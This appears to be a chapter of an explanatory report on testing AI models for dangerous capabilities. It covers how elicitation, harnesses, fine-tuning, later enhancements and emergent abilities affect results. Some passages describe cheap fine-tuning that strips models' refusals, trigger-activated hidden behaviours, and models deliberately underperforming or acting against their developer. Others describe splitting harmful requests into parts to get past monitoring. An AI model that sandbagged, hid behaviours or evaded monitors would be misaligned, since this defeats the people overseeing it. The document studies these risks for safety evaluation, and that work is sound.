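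In March 2023, when the GPT-4 results first attracted attention, Paul Christiano, who headed ARC, said he did not think the evaluations yet provided convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities. He suggested that fine-tuning might be the most important thing missing. For the time being, he saw the evaluations as practice that would help people learn to run them and build the institutions to do so. The pilot published later that year still did not include fine-tuning.

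### What Anthropic could have told ARC

In October 2023 Anthropic, whose model ARC had tested, described the same problem from the developer's side in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*. The company wrote that it had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but ended up taking staff off its own evaluations to give ARC full-time technical help. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the design of the audit. It added that getting a model to perform near its limits is a difficult research problem, and that most of the expertise is inside AI companies.

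Anthropic had some interest in presenting developers as essential to their own audits. But it was also admitting that a test of its own model had probably missed something, and a company has little to gain by making that up. Anthropic did not identify any dangerous ability that ARC had overlooked.

Auditors usually have good reason to keep the details of their tests secret, because a company that knows the questions in advance can prepare the model for them, even without meaning to cheat. But if the auditors share nothing, they lose the help of the people who know the model best. They could ease this conflict by freezing the version under test before revealing the test design. The developer's engineers could then help draw out the model's abilities but could no longer alter it. The auditors would still have to trust those engineers to do their best.

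Ordinary technical knowledge can also affect the result. Anthropic trained Claude to expect conversations in a particular format. Stanford's HELM, a project that compares many companies' models, put its questions to every model in the same way and did not use that format, which sometimes made Claude respond uncharacteristically. It was sensible to treat every model alike, but Anthropic thought the result gave a misleading picture of Claude.

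### Training the model for the task

Testers can answer Christiano's complaint most directly by collecting tasks that resemble the dangerous one, training the model on some of them, and scoring it on the rest. Very few examples are enough to remove refusals, and the training may also correct clumsy habits that no prompt can fix. If the model still fails, the case that it lacks the ability is much stronger.

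Fine-tuning is not conclusive, because it is only another method, and sometimes a worse one. Kojima and colleagues compared their results on the harder arithmetic problems with an earlier score of 33% for a fine-tuned GPT-3. The version of GPT-3 they used had no training for the task, but it scored 48.7% when the prompt contained eight worked examples. The underlying versions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a tester who treated the fine-tuned score as the maximum would have underestimated what that family of models could do. Adding a separate program to check the fine-tuned model's answers raised its score to 55%.

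Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several reasons why fine-tuning can fail to bring out a model's full ability. Fine-tuning often teaches a model to imitate human demonstrations, but the model may do better with methods that no person would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Demonstrations are also expensive, so there may be too few. If testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing, success on the first five may be a poor guide to performance on an unusual task among the others. Rewarding a model for success rather than for copying people avoids some of these problems, but only if the model happens to try the winning method during training.

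Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate a model. If the practice tasks are too close to the test, the model may learn a skill it did not have, and the score will measure the retrained model rather than the released one. This matters little if attackers could do the same training, but it matters more if they will only type requests into a website.

### Matching the attacker's effort

Another reply builds on the exception that Barnett and Thiergart allowed, under which testers need only get more out of a model than its likely attackers could. In Redwood Research's version, a team of testers stands in for the attackers and must have more labour and skill than they do. Redwood gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and would probably be more skilled. If hobbyists publish a better technique, the contractors can read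 about it too.

The comparison holds only while conditions stay fixed. When methods improve, the developer has to repeat the test, which it can do as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, no single team's testing can represent what all machine-learning researchers could do with the model.

Effort is also hard to measure in a way that allows the comparison. A budget in money or hours, such as Anthropic's limit of 1% of the training cost, is a reasonable measure for fine-tuning and repeated attempts. But the sentence that greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic cost nothing to add, and the programmer who outdid ARC's agents spent a few hours on the prompt. A lucky amateur could still find something that a hundred contractors have missed, although the chance gets smaller as the contractors try more things.

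Redwood treats the danger from a model that acts on its own as a separate problem, which the exception does not cover. For such a model, testers must predict whether real use will bring out behaviour that the test did not, and the model might underperform on purpose.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Testers who cannot be sure they have found the limit of a model's abilities can at least report how hard they looked, though a full account of the best way to draw out a dangerous ability also shows attackers how to do it. Kinniment and colleagues published their prompts, their overseers' interventions and transcripts of the runs, which allowed others to judge the result. However, they withheld the agents' code, and the programmer who repeated the study at first hesitated to release the new agent because doing so might speed up the development of such systems.

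A report that gives only a model's score can leave out how much the testers contributed to it, as a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 showed in 2026. The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. A model has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. The foundation's official leaderboard used one generic harness, or scaffolding, for every model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained why. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the higher score evidently came from the designers' intelligence.

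In July 2026 OpenAI found that the generic harness was lowering the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, as it does in its own products, and the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

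The scoring formula exaggerates some gains because it squares the ratio of human moves to the model's moves, so a model that needs twice as many moves as a human gets a quarter of the credit. But Sol did more than use fewer moves. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but regarded general settings as fair if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

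On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores on the same semi-private set of games with two different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, its best score was 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best score with the Standard harness.

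Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The Standard score shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and a comparison between companies would mean little if each used its own software. The adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features its developer designed for it. This higher score is more relevant to safety decisions, because any developer using OpenAI's service can switch those features on. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured something dangerous, and a rule had required stronger safeguards at 80%, the adapter score would have triggered the rule and the Standard score would not.

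ARC Prize labelled the two scores clearly and promised to report both in future, but others repeated the scores without the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many people had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admitted that its own coverage had done the same. The comparable scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, searched OpenAI's system card for Astra for the method behind an internal test of how often the model made things up, and found that the card did not give even the number of questions.

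## How a model changes after it has been tested

A test measures a model as it is on the day of the test. Someone may later make the model more capable, by giving it better tools or training it further, or less restrained, by undoing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Either change can mean that people use a different model from the one tested. A developer can prepare for lost refusals by testing a version that has none, but it cannot test for gains in ability from techniques that nobody has invented yet.

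### Abilities added after release

Toward the end of 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate how much models gain from post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Different techniques help on different tests, and nobody can say whether five extra points in mathematics are worth more than five extra points in a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a single unit, the amount of training computation that would have produced the same improvement. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain, and calculated it in four steps:

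1. Train a model with an amount of computation *C*, and measure its performance *p*.
2. Add the enhancement, and measure the improved performance *p\**.
3. Estimate the amount of computation *C′* that a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model trained with five times the computation. The definition assumes that developers use the computation efficiently in both cases, because a badly trained large model would make the enhancement look better than it is.

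Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other researchers' results, so they could often establish only a minimum for how much a technique improved a model. In one case, a model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a copy trained to recognise correct answers chose the best. With this technique, a model with 6 billion weights outscored one with 175 billion that lacked it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique improved the smaller model by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

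Training the model that checks solutions on each step, instead of only on the final answer, raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A model trained with about 200 times the computation scored 20 points higher than the smaller one when neither had this improvement. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, interpolation makes 8 points equivalent to 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8 times the computation.

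They sorted the enhancements into five kinds, which overlap in places. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Further training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
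| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several approaches and reflects on its failures | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

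"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", a paper from December 2023, estimated how much extra training computation would improve a model as much as techniques applied after its initial training. Most of the gains it could estimate were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The further training usually took less than 1% of the original computation, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many organisations could therefore afford to improve a frontier model, though very few can afford to train one. A government that watched only for very large training runs would not notice these improvements.

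Improving a model after testing can also take a lot of human work, however. The method that checked each step of a solution used very little computing, but people first had to label 800,000 steps. Even at five seconds each, the labeling would take more than a thousand hours.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, but they thought the figures together showed the typical size of the benefit. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish results from the tests where it does best. Some of the large models used for comparison were poorly trained for their size, which inflated the gains, and the team found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when it repeated the calculation with newer models. A figure may also be high only because extra computation does little to improve results on that test. One form of further training had a figure of more than 3,900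 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, which was what the training had optimised, but it brought no gain on many standard language tests.

Some enhancements have no compute-equivalent gain. Researchers had connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots, for example, and the resulting system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. A language model by itself cannot operate a robot, so no amount of extra training compute would match this enhancement. These cases may be the most important for safety, because an enhancement that lets a model do something entirely new won't appear as a modest improvement on an existing score.

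### What a gain of 5 does to a safety margin

Suppose a model without enhancements would become dangerous if trained with 300 units of computation. The developer wants a threefold margin, so it releases nothing trained with more than 100 units. A model trained with 90 units passes. Six months later, somebody publishes an enhancement that improves performance on the dangerous task as much as five times the training computation would. The model now performs like an unenhanced one trained with 450 units. The margin is gone, although the developer followed its rule and the test result was correct at the time. The limit would have had to be 60 units to allow for that enhancement.

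If a second enhancement also had a gain of 5 and the two gains multiplied, the developer would need a limit of 12 units. Davidson and colleagues doubted that gains usually multiply, because the totals soon become implausibly large and two techniques aimed at the same task may correct the same mistakes. If a model's errors are mostly careless slips, for example, a checker that catches them leaves little for a second technique to fix.

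The limited evidence varied widely between tasks. Training a model on cleaned scientific papers produced an estimated gain of 5 on a set of school mathematics problems. Having the model also answer each question many times and submit the most common answer raised the gain only to 6. On a set of harder problems, the same addition raised the estimate from 67 to 2,400. Davidson and colleagues distrusted the very high figures, one of which exceeded a million, because they came from extending a simple trend line well beyond the data. Few studies had measured enhancements both separately and together, so nobody could say where in this range a dangerous task would fall.

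Larger models also often benefit more than smaller ones from the same technique. A technique that helps today's model only slightly may therefore help its successor more, and a developer that sets its margin from past gains could set it too low.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer. A developer would restrict a model at a level of ability below the one it considered dangerous, so that later enhancements would not push the model past that level. The developer could lower the success rate at which it counts a task as passed, or the number of tasks a model must pass to trigger restrictions. They pointed to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts.

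A buffer is a sensible response to a gain that nobody can predict, but its size is a guess. A buffer that is too small fails, as the threefold margin did in the example, and a very large one keeps many harmless models off the market. The 2023 estimates don't show how large it should be, because they come from mathematics, programming and question answering, and a gain of 26 on school mathematics may be much less useful, or more, to someone planning a cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues recommended controlled experiments that compare enhanced and plain versions of the same family of models on tests chosen in advance.

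### Whose improvements matter most

METR (2024) ran an experiment that helps to distinguish what the developer adds to a model from what outsiders can add later. It tested several GPT-4 agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, setting up a simple website and answering hard questions with the help of the web. A basic agent completed about 5% of the tasks when it used the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and about 30% when it used the version OpenAI released in June 2023. METR put the rise at 26 percentage points, roughly as much as its best agent gained by moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

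METR then tried to improve on the June version by giving the agent more tools and better prompts. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one rated highest by a second model, which was trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings. The success rate rose by only another 8 points, to about 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, so outsiders can also unintentionally make a model perform below its ability.

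The 26 points include gains from work that OpenAI did before GPT-4's public release in March 2023, so not all of them represent a change after release. They still show how misleading a test of an unfinished model can be, as the ARC Evals pilot had already suggested with the early and launch versions of GPT-4. The result also partly answers the worry about enhancements, because others may find less to improve in a model that its developer has already trained well. METR called this conclusion tentative. It had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to perform, had no access to the weights, and had not tested dangerous abilities. OpenAI had presumably put less effort into those abilities, so more improvement might still be possible there.

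Later evidence has been mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the organisation's standard scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built around their own models. It measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Neither product beat METR's scaffolds, at least with the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A simple agent could apparently draw out most of what those models could do on such tasks.

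Gundlach, Brown and colleagues followed up the work of Davidson's team with results for 18 models on a public leaderboard of agents, and found much larger effects. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold let a model reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On one set of assistant tasks, however, changing the scaffold improved some models and harmed others. Some of the best scaffolds may also have been too closely fitted to their test to work elsewhere. A large saving matters for safety even if accuracy stays the same, because an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts. But because the effect depends on both the model and the task, a developer cannot use one measured gain as a standard correction for all its tests.

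### Refusals removed after release

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues examined how further training affects a model's refusals. They studied a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone approved by Meta could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without access to the weights. They gave each model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories that the companies' rules prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

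A very small amount of fine-tuning largely removed the refusals of both models, at a cost of less than a dollar for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers may use thousands or millions of examples to teach a model to refuse, so removing the behaviour took far less training than creating it. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless material also weakened the refusals, though to a lesser degree. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to be cautious. They gave the example of a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the original developer's safety work, and doesn't notice that its own training has undone part of it.

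A refusal test before release measures a behaviour that later training can remove. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, that result applies to the released model when its users cannot retrain it or have no reason to, but it is almost no evidence of how a retrained copy would behave. A test of underlying ability avoids this weakness if the tester first removes the refusals, as an attacker would.

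A tester who doesn't remove a model's refusals can mistake them for inability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released with open weights in August 2025, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline.

The study by Qi and colleagues is limited because its grades measured whether an answer broke the companies' rules, not whether a criminal could have used it successfully. A model that is willing to answer a harmful request may not be able to answer it well, so the damage that lost refusals can do depends on the model's ability. For a weak model, the damage may be slight even if the refusals disappear completely.

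Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest skill can retrain the model where the developer cannot see it. A safety claim that rests on an open-weight model's refusals therefore fails against a determined user. The refusals still have some value for ordinary users, who may never retrain the model and who benefit if it declines dangerous requests.

A developer that hosts its model has more options. It can decline to offer fine-tuning, screen the training material that customers send, or test each customised version before anyone uses it. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show that hosting alone is not enough, since OpenAI held the weights throughout. Qi and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to the screening. They also warned that a customer might train in a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which a later check could easily miss. They told OpenAI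 about their results before publishing them.

### Testing without safeguards

The simplest precaution is to test for dangerous abilities with a version of the model that does not refuse. Developers now do this routinely, as Anthropic did in its 2025 planning trial. If that version cannot help to build a weapon, removing the refusals from the released version will not make it able to.

However, further training can also add ability, and the unrestrained version shows only what the model can do before that training. If that version passes a test for a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on its safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use and restrict access, but one that publishes the weights has few safeguards left.

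### Worst-case fine-tuning

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set out the principle that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, described how OpenAI applied the principle. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but could not train one of that quality from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They first removed the model's refusals without reducing its general ability, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking.

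The retrained gpt-oss scored substantially higher on biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. OpenAI compared it with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse, since it judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and otherwise did worse. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even though some of the training targeted that weakness. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with web access.

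Hacking scores barely changed. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version scored zero on simulated attacks against computer networks unless the testers gave hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so retraining could not raise its scores by removing refusals. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already tried to correct these in earlier training. This fits METR's finding that others can improve a model less when it has already been trained well.

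Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group might run that many attempts while looking for flaws in published code, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field even after this training. This is much better evidence than the released model's refusal rate, and it is strongest for hacking, where the retrained model completed none of the simulated attacks unaided. The margin was thin in biology, where the retrained model was roughly level with o3, and people can keep improving gpt-oss for years. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High, partly because small improvements could together bring a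 model to that level.

The team said it might have missed the maximum because it had used small training sets and simple scaffolding, and had not restored the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. An experiment suggested that restoring that knowledge might not help much, since the model had seen about half as much biology-related material as OpenAI's o4-mini but performed similarly on biology tests.

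OpenAI also justified the release by comparing gpt-oss with models that were already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained those models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But the comparison is weak as a general rule. If every developer may release a model slightly better than the best one available, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level even though no single release seems to be a large advance. Wallace and colleagues saw this, and wrote that developers should also weigh the absolute risk.

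### Testing again and watching use

A developer that hosts its model can also retest it when somebody finds a better technique or when the developer has trained it further, and can then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can only warn the public and hold back its next model.

Davidson and colleagues thought that a developer could manage with a smaller buffer if it monitored how people used its model. If it saw a customer building something dangerous, it could limit features or the rate of requests. But much of an enhancement can be hidden from the developer. A customer's scaffolding runs on the customer's own computers, and the developer sees only a stream of requests, each of which may look harmless. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, partly because attackers can split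 a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Monitoring can reduce the buffer a developer needs, but it is another safeguard, so the developer has to test it and show how large the reduction is.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Test results can go out of date quickly even when the developer does not release the weights, as happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, had tested it on two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take a human expert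 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts but did not complete the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial system.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed the simulations "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. AISI noted that notable jumps in ability do not always coincide with the release of a new model.

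With only ten attempts, two equally able versions would show a gap at least as large as 3 against 6, in that direction, almost one time in five by chance. But other tests also favoured the newer version. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and separated an "early" version of the model from a much stronger "April" version. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

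Both simulations lacked active defenders, so neither result shows that the model could break into a well-protected company. AISI had said this in April, and had also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget. It could not have known from its first results that the next version would complete "Cooling Tower". According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version on 7 April. AISI's first results, published later that month, described a weaker model than the one already in use under the same name.

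## Capabilities that appear without warning and the timing of tests

Developers use test results to decide whether to keep training a model and whether to train a larger one. This assumes that a dangerous ability will first appear in a weaker form, early enough for a test to catch it. Research published in 2022 gave them reason to doubt that assumption, because large language models had acquired abilities that smaller models in the same family showed no sign of.

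### Jumps and surprises

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training computation increases, scores on such an ability stay near the level of guessing for a long stretch and then rise steeply. GPT-3's arithmetic is a well-known case, described by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion weights scored 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, scored 80%.

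Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted these jumps with a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, which falls so steadily with more data and computation that developers can forecast it before training. Performance on any one task can still change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly, because each task is a tiny part of what a model does. Similarly, one day's weather is harder to predict than the average for the season. The researchers warned that harmful abilities might also appear in large models without having existed in smaller ones.

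Emergence involves two claims, that an ability jumps with scale and that nobody can predict the jump. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. A developer could cope with a jump in a dangerous ability if it knew at what scale to expect one. Wei and colleagues inferred unpredictability from the jump itself, because when smaller models all score at the level of guessing, extrapolating from their scores predicts no improvement. That inference holds for someone who has only those scores, but other measurements might give an earlier sign.

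GPT-3's developers misjudged what a model would need to do better than guessing on a language test called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, did no better than guessing. The developers suggested that its design or training method might be responsible, and proposed trying a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat guessing without that change.

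### What a schedule of tests assumes

The objection to testing at intervals runs as follows:

1. A developer tests a model at certain points and continues training between them.
2. A clean result at one point justifies training to the next only if a dangerous ability would give some sign before then.
3. Some abilities appear over a short stretch of training with no earlier sign.
4. Therefore a clean result is weak evidence about the model at the next point.

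Most plans focus on the second step, and it is why Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to look for warning signs in smaller models first. Barnett and Thiergart called such signs precursor capabilities and identified two ways the plan could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability might be shorter than the interval between tests, or a third factor might produce both at once. For instance, a model that learns to notice and correct its own mistakes might improve at harmless planning tasks and at attacks on computer networks at the same time.

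Barnett and Thiergart thought the problem was worse when the danger was the model acting against its developer than when it was criminals misusing the model. A developer worried about misuse can test the finished model thoroughly and decline to release it, however suddenly the ability appeared. But a model that would act against its developer may already be dangerous while it is being trained and used inside the company, so a test at the end comes too late.

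### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability *p<sup>L</sup>*. An exact-match score, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer, will therefore be about *p<sup>L</sup>*.

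| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | All 20 tokens right | All tokens right in an answer of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 95% |

From the first row to the last, the chance of getting each token right rises by less than a quarter, but the exact-match score on the long answer rises about seventyfold. On the short answer, the same per-token improvement appears as a gradual rise in the score.

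Schaeffer and colleagues related exact-match scores, which count an answer only if every token is right, to the regular fall in loss as models grow. If the loss per token is (*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup> for a model with *N* weights, with *c* positive and *α* negative, the chance of a correct token is *e* raised to the power of minus that loss. The exact-match score for an answer of *L* tokens is then about exp[−*L*(*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>]. Half of the answers will be completely right once the loss has fallen to (ln 2)/*L*. For 20 tokens this is about 0.035, which corresponds to getting 96.6% of tokens right. A developer that tracks the loss on a task could therefore estimate how large a model must be before the exact-match score rises sharply, while one that tracks only the exact-match score would see almost no improvement before the jump.

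Small tests can hide early progress completely. A model that gets 80% of tokens right will get about 1.2% of 20-token answers entirely right, so it will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument against GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased when answers were four or five digits long. When the researchers instead scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact-match scoring.

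The team then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing ways of scoring accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified there. That share would mean less if most tasks used those two scores anyway, so a second check, on Google's LaMDA models, is better evidence. The team kept the tasks the same but replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. The team also created jumps on purpose. Small image-recognition networks improved smoothly with size, but jumps appeared when the researchers gave credit only for sets of images that the network had classified without any errors.

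### When every step has to be right

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper was more cautious. It claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the researchers' analysis, and did not rule out that large models can have such abilities. It also acknowledged that token errors are not really independent.

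The argument shows that a jump on a graph is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and it gives developers something to measure before the jump. But the harm a model can do may depend on its getting every step right. An attack on a company's network, for example, fails if it stops two-thirds of the way through. For such tasks the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and a jump in that score means a jump in danger even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

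AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If each step were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and 6 of 10 would imply about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of successful attacks. Real agents can often notice a failed step and try again, so their success rate rises less steeply and they succeed earlier than the formula predicts. A developer that relied on the formula could therefore underestimate a model's ability to complete long tasks.

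Smooth scores also require testers to know what should earn partial credit. In arithmetic they know every digit of the right answer, but they have no correct text for an attack that hasn't been invented yet. They can give partial credit for completed steps, as AISI does on "The Last Ones", if they know the steps in advance. A model that finds another route may get little partial credit and still succeed.

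Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss was improving even in small models that scored no better than guessing, but this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because similar jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

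Later work has found sudden gains in ability that still appear when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at points during their training, using C-Eval and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve markedly once the loss on the training text fell below a certain point. This is partly encouraging because developers can track that loss, but they would learn the threshold for a new ability only after some model had crossed it.

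*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition from different random starting points. Even with a continuous score, the results fell into two clusters, so two runs that differed only in their starting points could produce models with very different abilities. If large models behave this way, a clean test result from one training run is weak evidence about a second run of the same size. Developers can hardly check this, because training a frontier model dozens of times would be far too expensive.

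*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reported abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though these included word length and vocabulary, which have little to do with dangerous abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the claim that abilities emerge suddenly as contested.

### Four times the computation, or three months

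Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set the most definite testing schedule of that year. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which would allow training to stop before a model became dangerous if dangerous capabilities really did take six times as much effective compute as the warning signs. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

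The schedule works whenever the gap between warning and danger is larger than the interval between tests. Suppose that tests come at every fourfold increase in effective compute and the gap is threefold, with the warning at 200 units and the danger at 600. A model tested at 199 units passes, and by the next test, at 796, it is already dangerous. If the tests fall at random points relative to the warning, the chance that a model crosses both levels between two tests is 1 − (ln *g*)/(ln *k*), where *g* is the gap, *k* is the interval, and *g* is smaller than *k*. With a fourfold interval, the chance is about 21% for a threefold gap, 50% for a twofold gap, and 100% if the warning and the danger arrive together.

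Nobody could measure the sixfold gap in advance, because nobody had built a dangerous model and found how much effective compute it took. The unit of measurement adds to the difficulty, because Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. Ganguli and colleagues had found that loss fell smoothly while particular abilities jumped, so equal steps in effective compute need not bring equal steps in a dangerous ability.

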